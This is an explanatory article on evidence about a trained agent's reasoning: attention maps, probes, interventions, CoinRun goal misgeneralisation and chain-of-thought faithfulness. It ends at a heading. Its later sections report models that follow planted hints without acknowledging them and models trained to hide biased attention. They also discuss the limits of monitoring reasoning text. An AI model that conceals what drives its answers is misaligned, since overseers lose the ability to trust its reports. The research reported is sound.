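# Attention weights, behaviour and causal intervention as evidence of what a trained agent is reasoning about

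## What is an attention map, and what kinds of evidence are there?

An attention map is a table or, more often, a coloured picture of the attention weights that a neural network computes while producing its output. Most networks that produce such maps are transformers, the design behind current language models and many systems that play games or control robots. A transformer handles its input as a sequence of elements, and for each element it mixes in information from the others. An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one element contributes to such a mixture. The weights are easy to extract and draw, and people often present them as showing what the network was reasoning about when it chose a chess move or answered a question.

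Behaviour and causal intervention also provide evidence of what a trained agent was reasoning about. An agent here is a network whose outputs serve as moves, actions or answers. We can watch what the agent does, or change its internal states and see whether its output changes. How much an attention map adds to this evidence depends on what the numbers in it are, so we first explain how they are computed.

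### How a transformer computes attention weights

A transformer works on tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word in a language model, and it may be a square of the board in a chess network or a patch of a camera image in a robot's network. The network first turns the token at each position into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at a position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, and all communication between layers goes through it. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer puts into the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

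Attention layers move information between positions, while other layers transform the vector at each position separately. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value vector v. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, liken the query to a request for information. The key determines how well a position matches the request, and the value vector holds what the head will copy from that position.

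The weight that position j receives in the mixture for position i is

a_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

where q_i · k_j is the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns a set of scores into positive shares that sum to 1: it raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. In a model that writes text from left to right, j runs only over position i and the positions before it. This scaled dot-product form comes from the 2017 paper by Vaswani and colleagues that introduced the transformer. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, set it beside an older additive form from machine translation and report that the two generally give the same results.

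The head then adds to the residual stream at position i the vector

sum over j of a_ij · W_O · v_j

in which W_O is one more trained matrix, which converts the mixture into a vector of the stream's size.

For example, if a head has three positions to draw on and its keys have four entries, √d is 2. Dot products of 4, 2 and 0 then give scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For simplicity, the stream in this example has only two entries, and W_O · v_j is (1, 0) for the first position, (0, 1) for the second and (1, 1) for the third. The head then writes the weighted sum of these vectors, roughly (0.76, 0.33), to the stream.

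Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would have produced the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A position that matches the query badly can therefore get a weight of 0.67, as long as the other positions match worse.

An attention map arranges these weights in a table with one row for each i and one column for each j, so every row sums to 1. Each head has its own map, so a model with twelve layers of twelve heads produces 144 maps for a single input. Anyone who prints one of them in a paper has chosen it from those 144.

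### What a weight leaves out

The weight a_ij measures how much of position j this head mixes in at position i, but not what information it copies. Elhage and colleagues show this algebraically. The queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes and how it writes it, and the two pairs of matrices can be separated. Two heads in a chess network could therefore have identical maps while one copies a piece's type and the other copies its colour.

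The map also doesn't show why the scores came out as they did, or what happens to the copied information afterwards. Later layers may use it, leave it unused or remove it; Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear out what earlier layers wrote. After the first attention layer, the stream at position j also holds information from other positions, not just from token j. A head deep in the network that puts a large weight on the word "rook" may therefore be copying information about a different word.

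Brauwers and Frasincar give a much stronger reading, in which each weight directly indicates how important a vector is relative to the others for the problem at hand. This does not follow from the formula alone, because a vector's importance for the output depends on the entire computation, and the weight belongs to only one step of it. Whether weights match importance in practice is an empirical question. A long dispute over it began in 2019 with the claim that attention is not explanation.

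The name "attention" has probably encouraged the stronger reading. Bibal and colleagues recount that attention mechanisms draw on the intuition that people build up a view of a scene by focusing on its relevant parts in turn. But a softmax gives some weight to every position it covers, and a weighted average need not behave like human attention. Bibal and colleagues describe a 2020 eye-tracking comparison by Sood and colleagues, in which human and machine attention were more alike on easier tasks. Greater distance from human attention went with worse performance for two older kinds of network, but not for XLNet, a transformer. "Attention" is best treated as the technical name of a quantity, and any psychological meaning needs further argument.

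### Three levels of evidence

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, sort evidence about machine cognition into a behavioural, a representational and a mechanistic level. Their illustration is a test from developmental psychology. Maxi's chocolate is in the blue cupboard, and while he is away someone moves it to the green one. Where will he look for it? A child, or a model, that keeps track of Maxi's false belief will answer "blue".

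Behavioural evidence consists only of inputs and outputs, including any reasoning text the model writes. Researchers ask the question and score the answer. This method works with any system, even one whose internals are secret, and allows comparison with human scores. Its weakness is that the answer "blue" may also come from a memorised test item or a surface regularity in the story.

Representational evidence shows that researchers can read some piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from those activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linear version as ŷ = g(W·h + b), where h is the activation vector at some layer, W and b are the numbers that the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. For the Maxi story,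 researchers would train one probe for where Maxi believes the chocolate is and another for where it really is. If both succeed, the model encodes the distinction between Maxi's belief and reality, which the test depends on.

A powerful probe may learn to work out the answer by itself, in which case its success isn't evidence that the model represents the answer. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports a common belief that they reveal features the model uses, while more complex probes may infer features of their own. But even a linear probe may decode information that the model never uses. Activations can hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as leftovers from earlier processing. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore treats a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information that the model could use.

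Failed probes also need careful interpretation, because the information may still be present. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that no simple decoder can extract. The rest of the visual system later makes that identity explicit.

Mechanistic evidence comes from changing a model's internal states to test whether it uses the information they encode to produce its output. Researchers can remove a component's contribution or replace it with a neutral value (ablation), swap in an activation from a run on another input (activation patching), or push the activations along a direction that a probe has found. In the Maxi story, researchers would change the activations that encode Maxi's belief to represent the green cupboard instead of the blue one, then ask the question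 again. If the model now answers "green", the encoded belief probably helps cause its answer.

A similar experiment has been done. van Duijn and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues, in 2024, trained probes on two fairly small language models and could decode the protagonist's belief separately from the true state of affairs. Steering the activations along the probes' directions then changed how well the models did, including on tasks the probes had not been trained for. Such results are still scarce. They require access to a model's weights (its trained parameters, not its attention weights), which confines most of the work to small models and narrow tasks. Companies can run the experiments on their own largest models, but outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

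Interventions often change an answer's probability without changing which answer the model prefers. Researchers commonly measure these partial effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. A chess network that gives a move a probability of 0.73 has log odds of about 1 for it. If an intervention lowers the log odds by 2, to −1, the probability falls to 1/(1+e), or about 0.27. The same drop in log odds lowers a probability of 0.99 only to 0.93. The second change in probability is much smaller, but the odds fall by a factor of 7.4 in both cases. Log odds suit transformers because the network's final step is usually another softmax, which turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities. A sizeable shift in log odds may still leave the model's preferred answer unchanged, so the scale can make an intervention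 seem more effective than it was.

An attention map does not fit well into any of these levels. It comes from inside the network, so it is more than behavioural evidence. But unlike a probe, it does not identify any information, and obtaining it involves no intervention. It shows a route along which information could have travelled, so researchers can use it to form hypotheses about where to intervene.

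### Faithful and plausible explanations

People who show an attention map beside a model's answer usually offer it as an explanation, and an explanation can be judged by two standards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the forecast. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

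They also use a hypothetical system to show that a useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the highlights that look sensible and discount the others, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answer.

In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues trained text classifiers on gender-biased data and penalised them for putting attention weight on words such as pronouns (summarised by Bibal and colleagues). The models kept using the pronouns, but their attention maps no longer showed it. People who looked at the maps came to believe that the models were unbiased, which shows that a reader cannot tell a faithful map from an unfaithful one by looking. The researchers produced this result deliberately, so it is little evidence of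 how often ordinary training produces misleading maps.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They treat a heat-map, such as an attention map, as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, which can be tested. They also expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because explanations simplify, so they would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than whether it is faithful without qualification. There is still no agreed measure, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which researchers rely on stand-in measures whose results can vary across tasks and models.

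### A working test for "the agent reasons about X"

Let X be something that an agent might take into account, such as an obstacle in a robot's path or Maxi's belief about his chocolate. One can then give the statement that the agent reasons about X a testable content:

1. Some internal state of the agent carries information about X.
2. The agent's output depends on that state.
3. Changing the state changes the output in the way that a change in X would.

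The conditions above are close to three that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a language model represents something: information, use and misrepresentation. *Language Models as Models of Language* matches each of Harding's conditions to an experiment. A successful probe supports the information condition. A drop in performance after researchers remove the information supports the use condition. To test for misrepresentation, researchers push the state towards the correct value in cases where it was wrong and see whether the model's performance improves. Condition 3 above is somewhat broader, since it requires the output to follow the state whether the new value is true or false.

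The first two conditions are not enough, because one state can carry several things at once. If deleting it makes the agent play worse, the cause may be the loss of X or of something else the state held. Changing the state in a specific way is more informative than deleting it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests editing a language model's internal representation of the word "these" from plural to singular and checking whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples". General damage would be unlikely to produce that particular shift. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces this reasoning to James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which one changes a single factor as little as possible, holds the rest fixed, and observes the outcome.

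Othello-GPT, a small transformer, meets all three conditions. It was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, and was never shown a board or the rules. According to van Duijn and colleagues, probes could recover the state of the board from the activations, and when researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The first probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board themselves. Later work removed this doubt by finding a linear code, but only after researchers labelled the squares "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A negative result may therefore mean only that the experimenter described X in terms that don't match the variable the network uses.

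Other negative results need similar caution because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a system can use a state internally, for instance to hold something in working memory, without any effect on what it does at that moment. Positive results are also limited, because Harding ties her conditions to a particular task, and a network that represents X during one task may not represent it during another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this sacrifices too much generality, and it also drops the misrepresentation condition. The objection has some force for a general theory of representation, but tying the conditions to a task seems right for judging what an agent was reasoning about on a given occasion.

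This is a working test, and philosophers dispute what more reasoning requires. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes three accounts of inference. Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require only that the step from one state to the next follow a rule that is built into the system and responds to the structure of the states, whether or not the thinker endorses it. Cameron Buckner requires still less, and counts flexible judgements of similarity, such as a lioness's recognition that a giraffe stuck in sand is safe to attack. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that if language models think at all, they do so only by association.

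A system that only associates words could pass the working test. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a language model often continues "smoke" with "fire" because the two words frequently occur together in its training data. Such a model might well have an internal state that carries the information that there is smoke, and changing that state might well make "fire" less likely, as deleting the smoke from the text would. All three conditions would then hold, but Boghossian would not count this as inference. This would not be a problem for the view in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025), which finds no meaningful difference between reasoning in language models and inference under uncertainty, and favours studying the measurable properties of the latter. The disagreement is about which kinds of transition between states count as reasoning,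 whereas the working test checks only whether information about X helped to produce the output.

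## What can behaviour show about an agent's reasoning?

Two different computations can give the same output on every input that anyone has tried. A program that has answered a thousand multiplication questions correctly may multiply, or it may look up the answers in a table. A question from outside the table would reveal the difference. But two sorting programs that use different methods return the same list for every possible input, so their outputs will never reveal which method each one uses, although their running times might. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one account of what produced it.

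People who study a trained agent through its behaviour look for inputs on which rival accounts of its reasoning predict different behaviour. If no such input exists, they need evidence from inside the agent.

### A worked example with likelihood ratios

Imagine a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and a coin lies at the right end. The agent nearly always gets the coin. One explanation is that it seeks the coin, and another is that it runs right. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The ratios below use invented numbers.

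| Observation | Probability if it seeks the coin | Probability if it runs right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin on an ordinary level | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Gets the coin after we move it | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| Misses the coin after we move it | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1/18 |

We update by multiplying our starting odds by the ratio. Each success on an ordinary level multiplies the odds by 1, so even a hundred successes leave them unchanged. If we start with even odds, one success with a moved coin makes "seeks the coin" 9.5 times as probable as "runs right", giving it a probability of about 0.90. One miss would instead make "runs right" 18 times as probable as "seeks the coin".

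The calculation compares only the accounts that we have thought of. For example, the table leaves out an agent that heads for the nearest wall, which would also do well on ordinary levels. The calculation also depends on the figure of 0.10, a guess at how often an agent that ignores the coin would run into it by accident. In a real experiment, researchers would have to measure this rate.

### The CoinRun experiment

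*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they did not see in training. A computer generates the levels, any collision with an obstacle kills the agent, and the coin at the far right is the only reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Nobody could have seen the problem in the training levels, because there the agent reached the coin whenever it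 reached the right-hand end.

The claim that an agent "ignored" the coin needs a baseline, because an agent heading right will sometimes hit the coin by chance. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would collect a coin that was invisible to it. In a later retest, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, rather than from any interest in coins. If we replace the invented 0.10 with 0.555, most of the information is in the misses, because each success favours "seeks the coin" by a factor of only 1.7, while each miss favours "runs right" by a factor of about 9.

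In the training levels the coin lay next to a wall, so the agents might have learned to head for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This is strong evidence that the agent's movements were not aimed at the wall.

Their training method also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The agent's actions, however, took it past the wall. Someone who watched only those actions would have had no reason to suspect that the critic's estimate peaked at the wall, and in this case there is no single answer to what the whole system's goal is.

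The problem could be remedied without looking inside the network. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour on the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level went on to find coins anywhere in a level. These changes to training dealt with the coin's position, but an agent's target has other features too. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the rewarded object was a yellow diagonal line, so training left open whether colour or shape mattered. When the agents later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, they mostly followed colour, going for the gem 89% of the time.

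Langosco and colleagues also define goal-seeking by comparing likelihoods. They ask whether an agent's path is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking policies or under a mixture of policies without goals, which they call devices. In a small grid world, a policy that always went to the goal's old location was classed as goal-seeking with a probability of 0.9999, as was one that found the goal wherever it was. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck elsewhere. This test separates incompetence from the competent pursuit of a wrong goal, but identifying the goal takes a further calculation, which needs a prior probability for every goal the agent might have. They concede that such a prior is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

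Some differences between goals would not show up however many levels we tested an agent on, just as more tests would not distinguish the two sorting programs. For example, if we double every reward, the ranking of possible policies stays the same, so an agent that maximises the doubled rewards acts exactly like one that maximises the originals.

### Tests that rival accounts would fail

The permeable wall was a good test because it changed one feature of the level, and the rival accounts predicted different outcomes. Good behavioural experiments generally work this way and include a control to show what happens without the change. Success alone is weak evidence of understanding if an agent without it would probably have succeeded too.

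Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) applied a similar standard in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions in which players must discover both the rules and the goal. Actions alone are ambiguous in these games, since someone who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a mistake. The researchers counted a rule as grasped once the player stated it correctly or gave "strong behavioral evidence" of understanding it. Such evidence requires a purposeful prediction, a diagnostic action or a plan, followed by an outcome that "rules out live alternative explanations". Setting off a mechanism by accident, following a forced route or merely completing the level does not count.

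By this standard, the CoinRun agents' success on ordinary levels was no evidence that they had learned to seek coins. Applying it takes judgement, because someone has to decide which alternatives are still plausible. Liu and colleagues had a language model propose the labels and found 97 of 100 correct when they checked by hand. But a check like this can only test the labels against the recorded evidence, not against what the player understood.

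A test may also need to run for longer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied models that give the same answer now and then respond differently to new evidence. Their task concerns a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown. An ideal observer who starts with no preference, and has seen k heads in n tosses, gives the next toss a probability of heads of

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

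An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and an observer who has seen twenty in forty both give the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads, so that prediction does not show how much evidence an observer has. After one more head, the first observer's prediction rises to 0.60 and the second's only to 0.51.

In the experiment, language models received the same evidence either as a list of 64 coin tosses or as a summary giving the number of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two alike. The researchers selected cases in which a model's two estimates agreed to within 0.02, then added the same sixteen new tosses to both. In four of six models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. In a fifth, the estimate based on the list moved 2.5 times as far as the other, and in the sixth, both moved alike.

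Li and colleagues also measured how many new tosses a model treated as equal to an old belief. The correct number was 64. Across nine models, the number ranged from 20 to 53 when the belief was presented as a list and from 9 to 151 when it was presented as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the counts, and the number was between 58 and 67 for both forms.

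The researchers propose that these models keep no running count of evidence and work out its weight afresh from the text each time. In one test that went beyond behaviour, they hid the first 48 outcomes of a list from the positions after the list. One model then kept only about a third of its original belief, although it had processed the visible outcomes with access to the hidden ones. The explanation seems plausible, but the researchers leave open how the networks would do this internally, and the study covers only one artificial task. It gives firmer support for the practical lesson that two identical answers are poor evidence of identical internal states, and that a few further inputs may be enough to reveal the difference.

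The choice of control matters as much as the choice of input. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) asked whether the reasoning a model writes before acting affects the action. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reads the start of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right in about 13% of cases. Without writing any reasoning, the model speaks in 99% of the cases where it should stay silent. With reasoning, this falls to 23%.

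When Mendi and Bent cut the model's reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of its decisions changed. When they instead replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, as if the model were reverting to a default of speaking without reasoning. Much of the effect of the cut therefore came from disrupting the format. The difference of 12.6 percentage points between the conditions is an estimate of how much the content of the half left in place contributed.

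The effect is modest but statistically clear, though filler is an imperfect control because irrelevant text in place of reasoning may itself disturb the model. The effect also varied after further training. Three training runs with the same reward for correct decisions gave differences of +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points, so in the second run filler preserved more decisions than half of the real reasoning did. Rewarding the model for depending on its reasoning did not increase the difference, which was 6.3 to 11.0 points after those runs, compared with 12.6 originally. Mendi and Bent suspect that this reward encouraged the model to depend on the presence of reasoning text rather than on its content.

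### The chain of thought as behaviour

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, is an output like any other, so its faithfulness has to be tested even though it looks like a direct record of how the model reached that answer. Researchers usually test this by adding something to the question that should affect the answer and checking whether the text mentions it.

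Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their design and repeats it on other models. A model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then receives the same question with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it or a tag that appears to contain the answer key. If the model switches to the hinted option, the experimenters treat the hint as the cause and look for it in the chain of thought. The faithfulness rate is

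(switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

Young reports that Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) both give a figure below 20% for the same study. The summaries may refer to different averages, since rates vary a good deal between kinds of hint. On any of these figures, the models usually didn't mention the hints that had changed their answers.

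In an example from *CRoS* (2026), seven versions of a model each found the right answer to a number-sequence problem, which was 1. After a hint, they all switched to 0, and most argued that 0 was correct without mentioning the hint. A reader who saw only that argument would take the error for an ordinary arithmetic mistake.

Later work found more varied results. Young tested twelve open-weight models on 498 questions and counted 10,276 switched answers. The rate at which the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, from 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation to 79.4% when the hint supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

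These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader criterion. For hints that appeal to an expert, the acknowledgement rate was 97.3% when key phrases such as "the professor said" were enough, and 53.9% when a language model judged whether the reasoning actually relied on the hint. A text can mention the professor and still present the answer as the result of independent thought. The denominator is another source of error, because a model may switch to the hinted option by chance, and its reasoning would then be right to leave the hint out.

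Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, corrected for this by subtracting how often a model picks the same wrong option without a hint. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions each model could normally answer. They were mainly interested in a 2025 idea from Emmons and colleagues that if a model must work something out in writing to follow a hint, the hint should become visible in the chain of thought.

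Every model followed some of the simple hints that stated the answer, often without saying so. The rate of undisclosed following was 3 to 38 percentage points above chance, and was highest for GPT-5.5. When hints required a calculation, this rate fell close to chance for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always disclosed it.

This supports the idea, with some reservations. Dhoot and colleagues cannot tell whether a model declined a difficult hint because it could not decode it or because it was less inclined to use a hint once it had to reason openly. The models also differ in what they can work out without text. Most of them needed to write out a multiplication of large numbers, while Claude Opus 4.8 did nearly as well without writing anything. The models tended to reason openly even where they could have followed the hint silently. The rate at which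 they followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type, so necessity cannot fully explain their openness. The researchers suspect that training has made it a habit, and warn that further training against a monitor might remove it.

Planted hints are artificial, so low rates of acknowledgement might not carry over to ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses standard questions without hints and looks for inconsistencies, such as a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. It finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

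*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that all such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. This is correct, but a hint test still supports a causal conclusion, because the experimenters changed only the hint and, over many questions, the answers shifted towards it more often than would be expected by chance. If the reasoning text omits the hint, it is an incomplete account of what produced the answer, whatever the internal mechanism was. A mention of the hint is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the rest of the text may still be a rationalisation.

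### Practical questions and hidden computations

Behaviour can thus refute an explanation of an agent's mechanism without anyone examining the network's internals, and for many practical purposes it is the evidence that matters most. Someone deciding whether a CoinRun agent is good enough needs its success rate on the levels it will face. If the tests represent those levels well, an internal account of why it succeeds would add little. Something similar holds for people who read a model's chain of thought to catch misconduct. Young recounts an argument by Bowen Baker and colleagues that such text can be useful for monitoring even if it is not a faithful record of the model's reasoning, as long as its content correlates with the misconduct.

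But a monitor of this sort can only detect what the model writes down. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Chen and colleagues concluded that monitoring can flag undesired behaviour but cannot rule it out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer, so the later steps could not have led them to it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports Mirtaheri and Belkin's finding that probes applied before a model has written any reasoning predict its use of a hint as well as a language model does after reading the entire text. The activations evidently carry information about hint use before the model writes any text to monitor, although a probe alone does not show that the model uses that information.

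An agent can also reason correctly without this showing in its output. A chess network may solve a position internally and still play the wrong move, and a record of its games would contain only the mistake.

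## Do the most attended inputs matter most?

People who read an attention map as an explanation usually assume that the words with the largest weights did most to produce the answer. Researchers can check this by removing a word, or the weight on it, and measuring how much the output changes. Two teams tested the assumption independently. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed the weights themselves and looked for changes in the model's decision. Both teams studied recurrent text classifiers, which transformers have since largely displaced, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. However, newer tests on transformers face the same difficulties that these teams did.

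### Recurrent classifiers with one attention layer

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time, computing a vector called the hidden state from each word and the previous state. Jain and Wallace mainly used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and joins the two states at each word. The joined vector for each word, h_t, can carry information from anywhere in the text.

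A single attention layer sits on top. It gives each h_t a weight α_t and adds up the weighted vectors:

h_α = sum over t of α_t · h_t

A simple final layer computes the prediction from the weighted sum h_α alone, so the classifier has only one attention map for each text. If attention weights measure importance in any network, they seem likely to do so in one this simple.

Jain and Wallace trained such models to classify film reviews, news stories, newsgroup posts, hospital records and tweets about the side effects of drugs. They also trained models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

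### Gradients and leave-one-out effects

For each word, Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed and computed a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when the word's input changes very slightly. They also computed a leave-one-out effect by deleting the word, rerunning the model and measuring how far the output moved. With two classes, this is the change in the probability of either class.

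They then asked whether attention ranks the words of a text in the same order as these measures. Kendall's τ (tau) compares two rankings by going through every pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means that the two rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

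The table shows mean values for three of the tasks. Where the two classes differ, it gives both.

| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
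| Diabetes in hospital records (negative, positive) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |

For the newsgroup posts, τ was about 0.1, which means the two rankings agreed on only 55% of pairs. Correlations were much higher with the averaging encoder, a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer takes the weighted average.

Jain and Wallace suggest that the recurrent encoder causes the problem. An attention map shows a weight over the word "waste", but the weight applies to a hidden state that may also contain information from much of the rest of the review. In the averaging encoder, the vector at "waste" comes from that word alone.

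The averaging encoder's attention weights correlate highly with gradients partly because of how the gradients are calculated. When the attention weights are fixed, the gradient for a word in this model equals its attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the word, so the two rankings necessarily resemble each other. But leave-one-out effects, which are measured by actually deleting words, also correlated more strongly with attention in the averaging encoder, by about 0.375 on average. Later work supports the same diagnosis. Bibal and colleagues report that when Tutek and Šnajder trained recurrent classifiers to keep each hidden state close to its own word, attention gave more faithful explanations.

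Jain and Wallace treat the diabetes task as an exception, where a few words in a discharge summary are almost decisive when they occur. They report that attention matched the other measures better for patients whom the model classed as diabetic. The averages in the table don't show this, since both correlations are lower for positive cases than for negative ones. A separate test, in which they shuffled the attention weights at random, gives better support. The shuffling changed the predictions a good deal for positive diabetes cases but had little effect in most other tasks.

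### Noise and the lack of a ground truth

Kendall's τ can be low even when two rankings agree perfectly about the words that matter, because it counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. Suppose that 10 words in a 100-word review affect the prediction, and that attention and gradients both place these 10 above the rest, in the same order, but order the other 90 at random. Of the 4,950 pairs, 945 involve at least one important word, and the rankings agree on all of them. Agreements and disagreements among the remaining 4,005 pairs cancel out on average, so τ is about 0.19.

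Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem and offer two replies. First, noise of this kind should also weaken the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out effects, yet that correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out effects. Second, the noise should also affect the averaging encoder, which read the same texts. These replies show that noise is unlikely to be the entire cause. They don't rule out that attention picks out the few most important words, and Jain and Wallace leave that possibility open.

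The difficulty persists in newer models. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares ablation effects with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. In two recent language models, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens had low scores, which gave noise more influence. This check covered only ten responses from each model.

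There is also no ground truth for importance. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a word. Deleting the word is a large change, but it can leave ungrammatical text unlike anything in the training data. Jain and Wallace say that neither measure should be treated as the truth, and that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. The low correlations are still evidence against reading the weights as a ranking of importance, because the two measures largely agreed with each other but not with attention.

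According to Bibal and colleagues, even Wiegreffe and Pinter, whose reply opened the dispute, accepted this experiment and its result. They objected to a different argument by Jain and Wallace, based on alternative attention maps that leave the prediction unchanged.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

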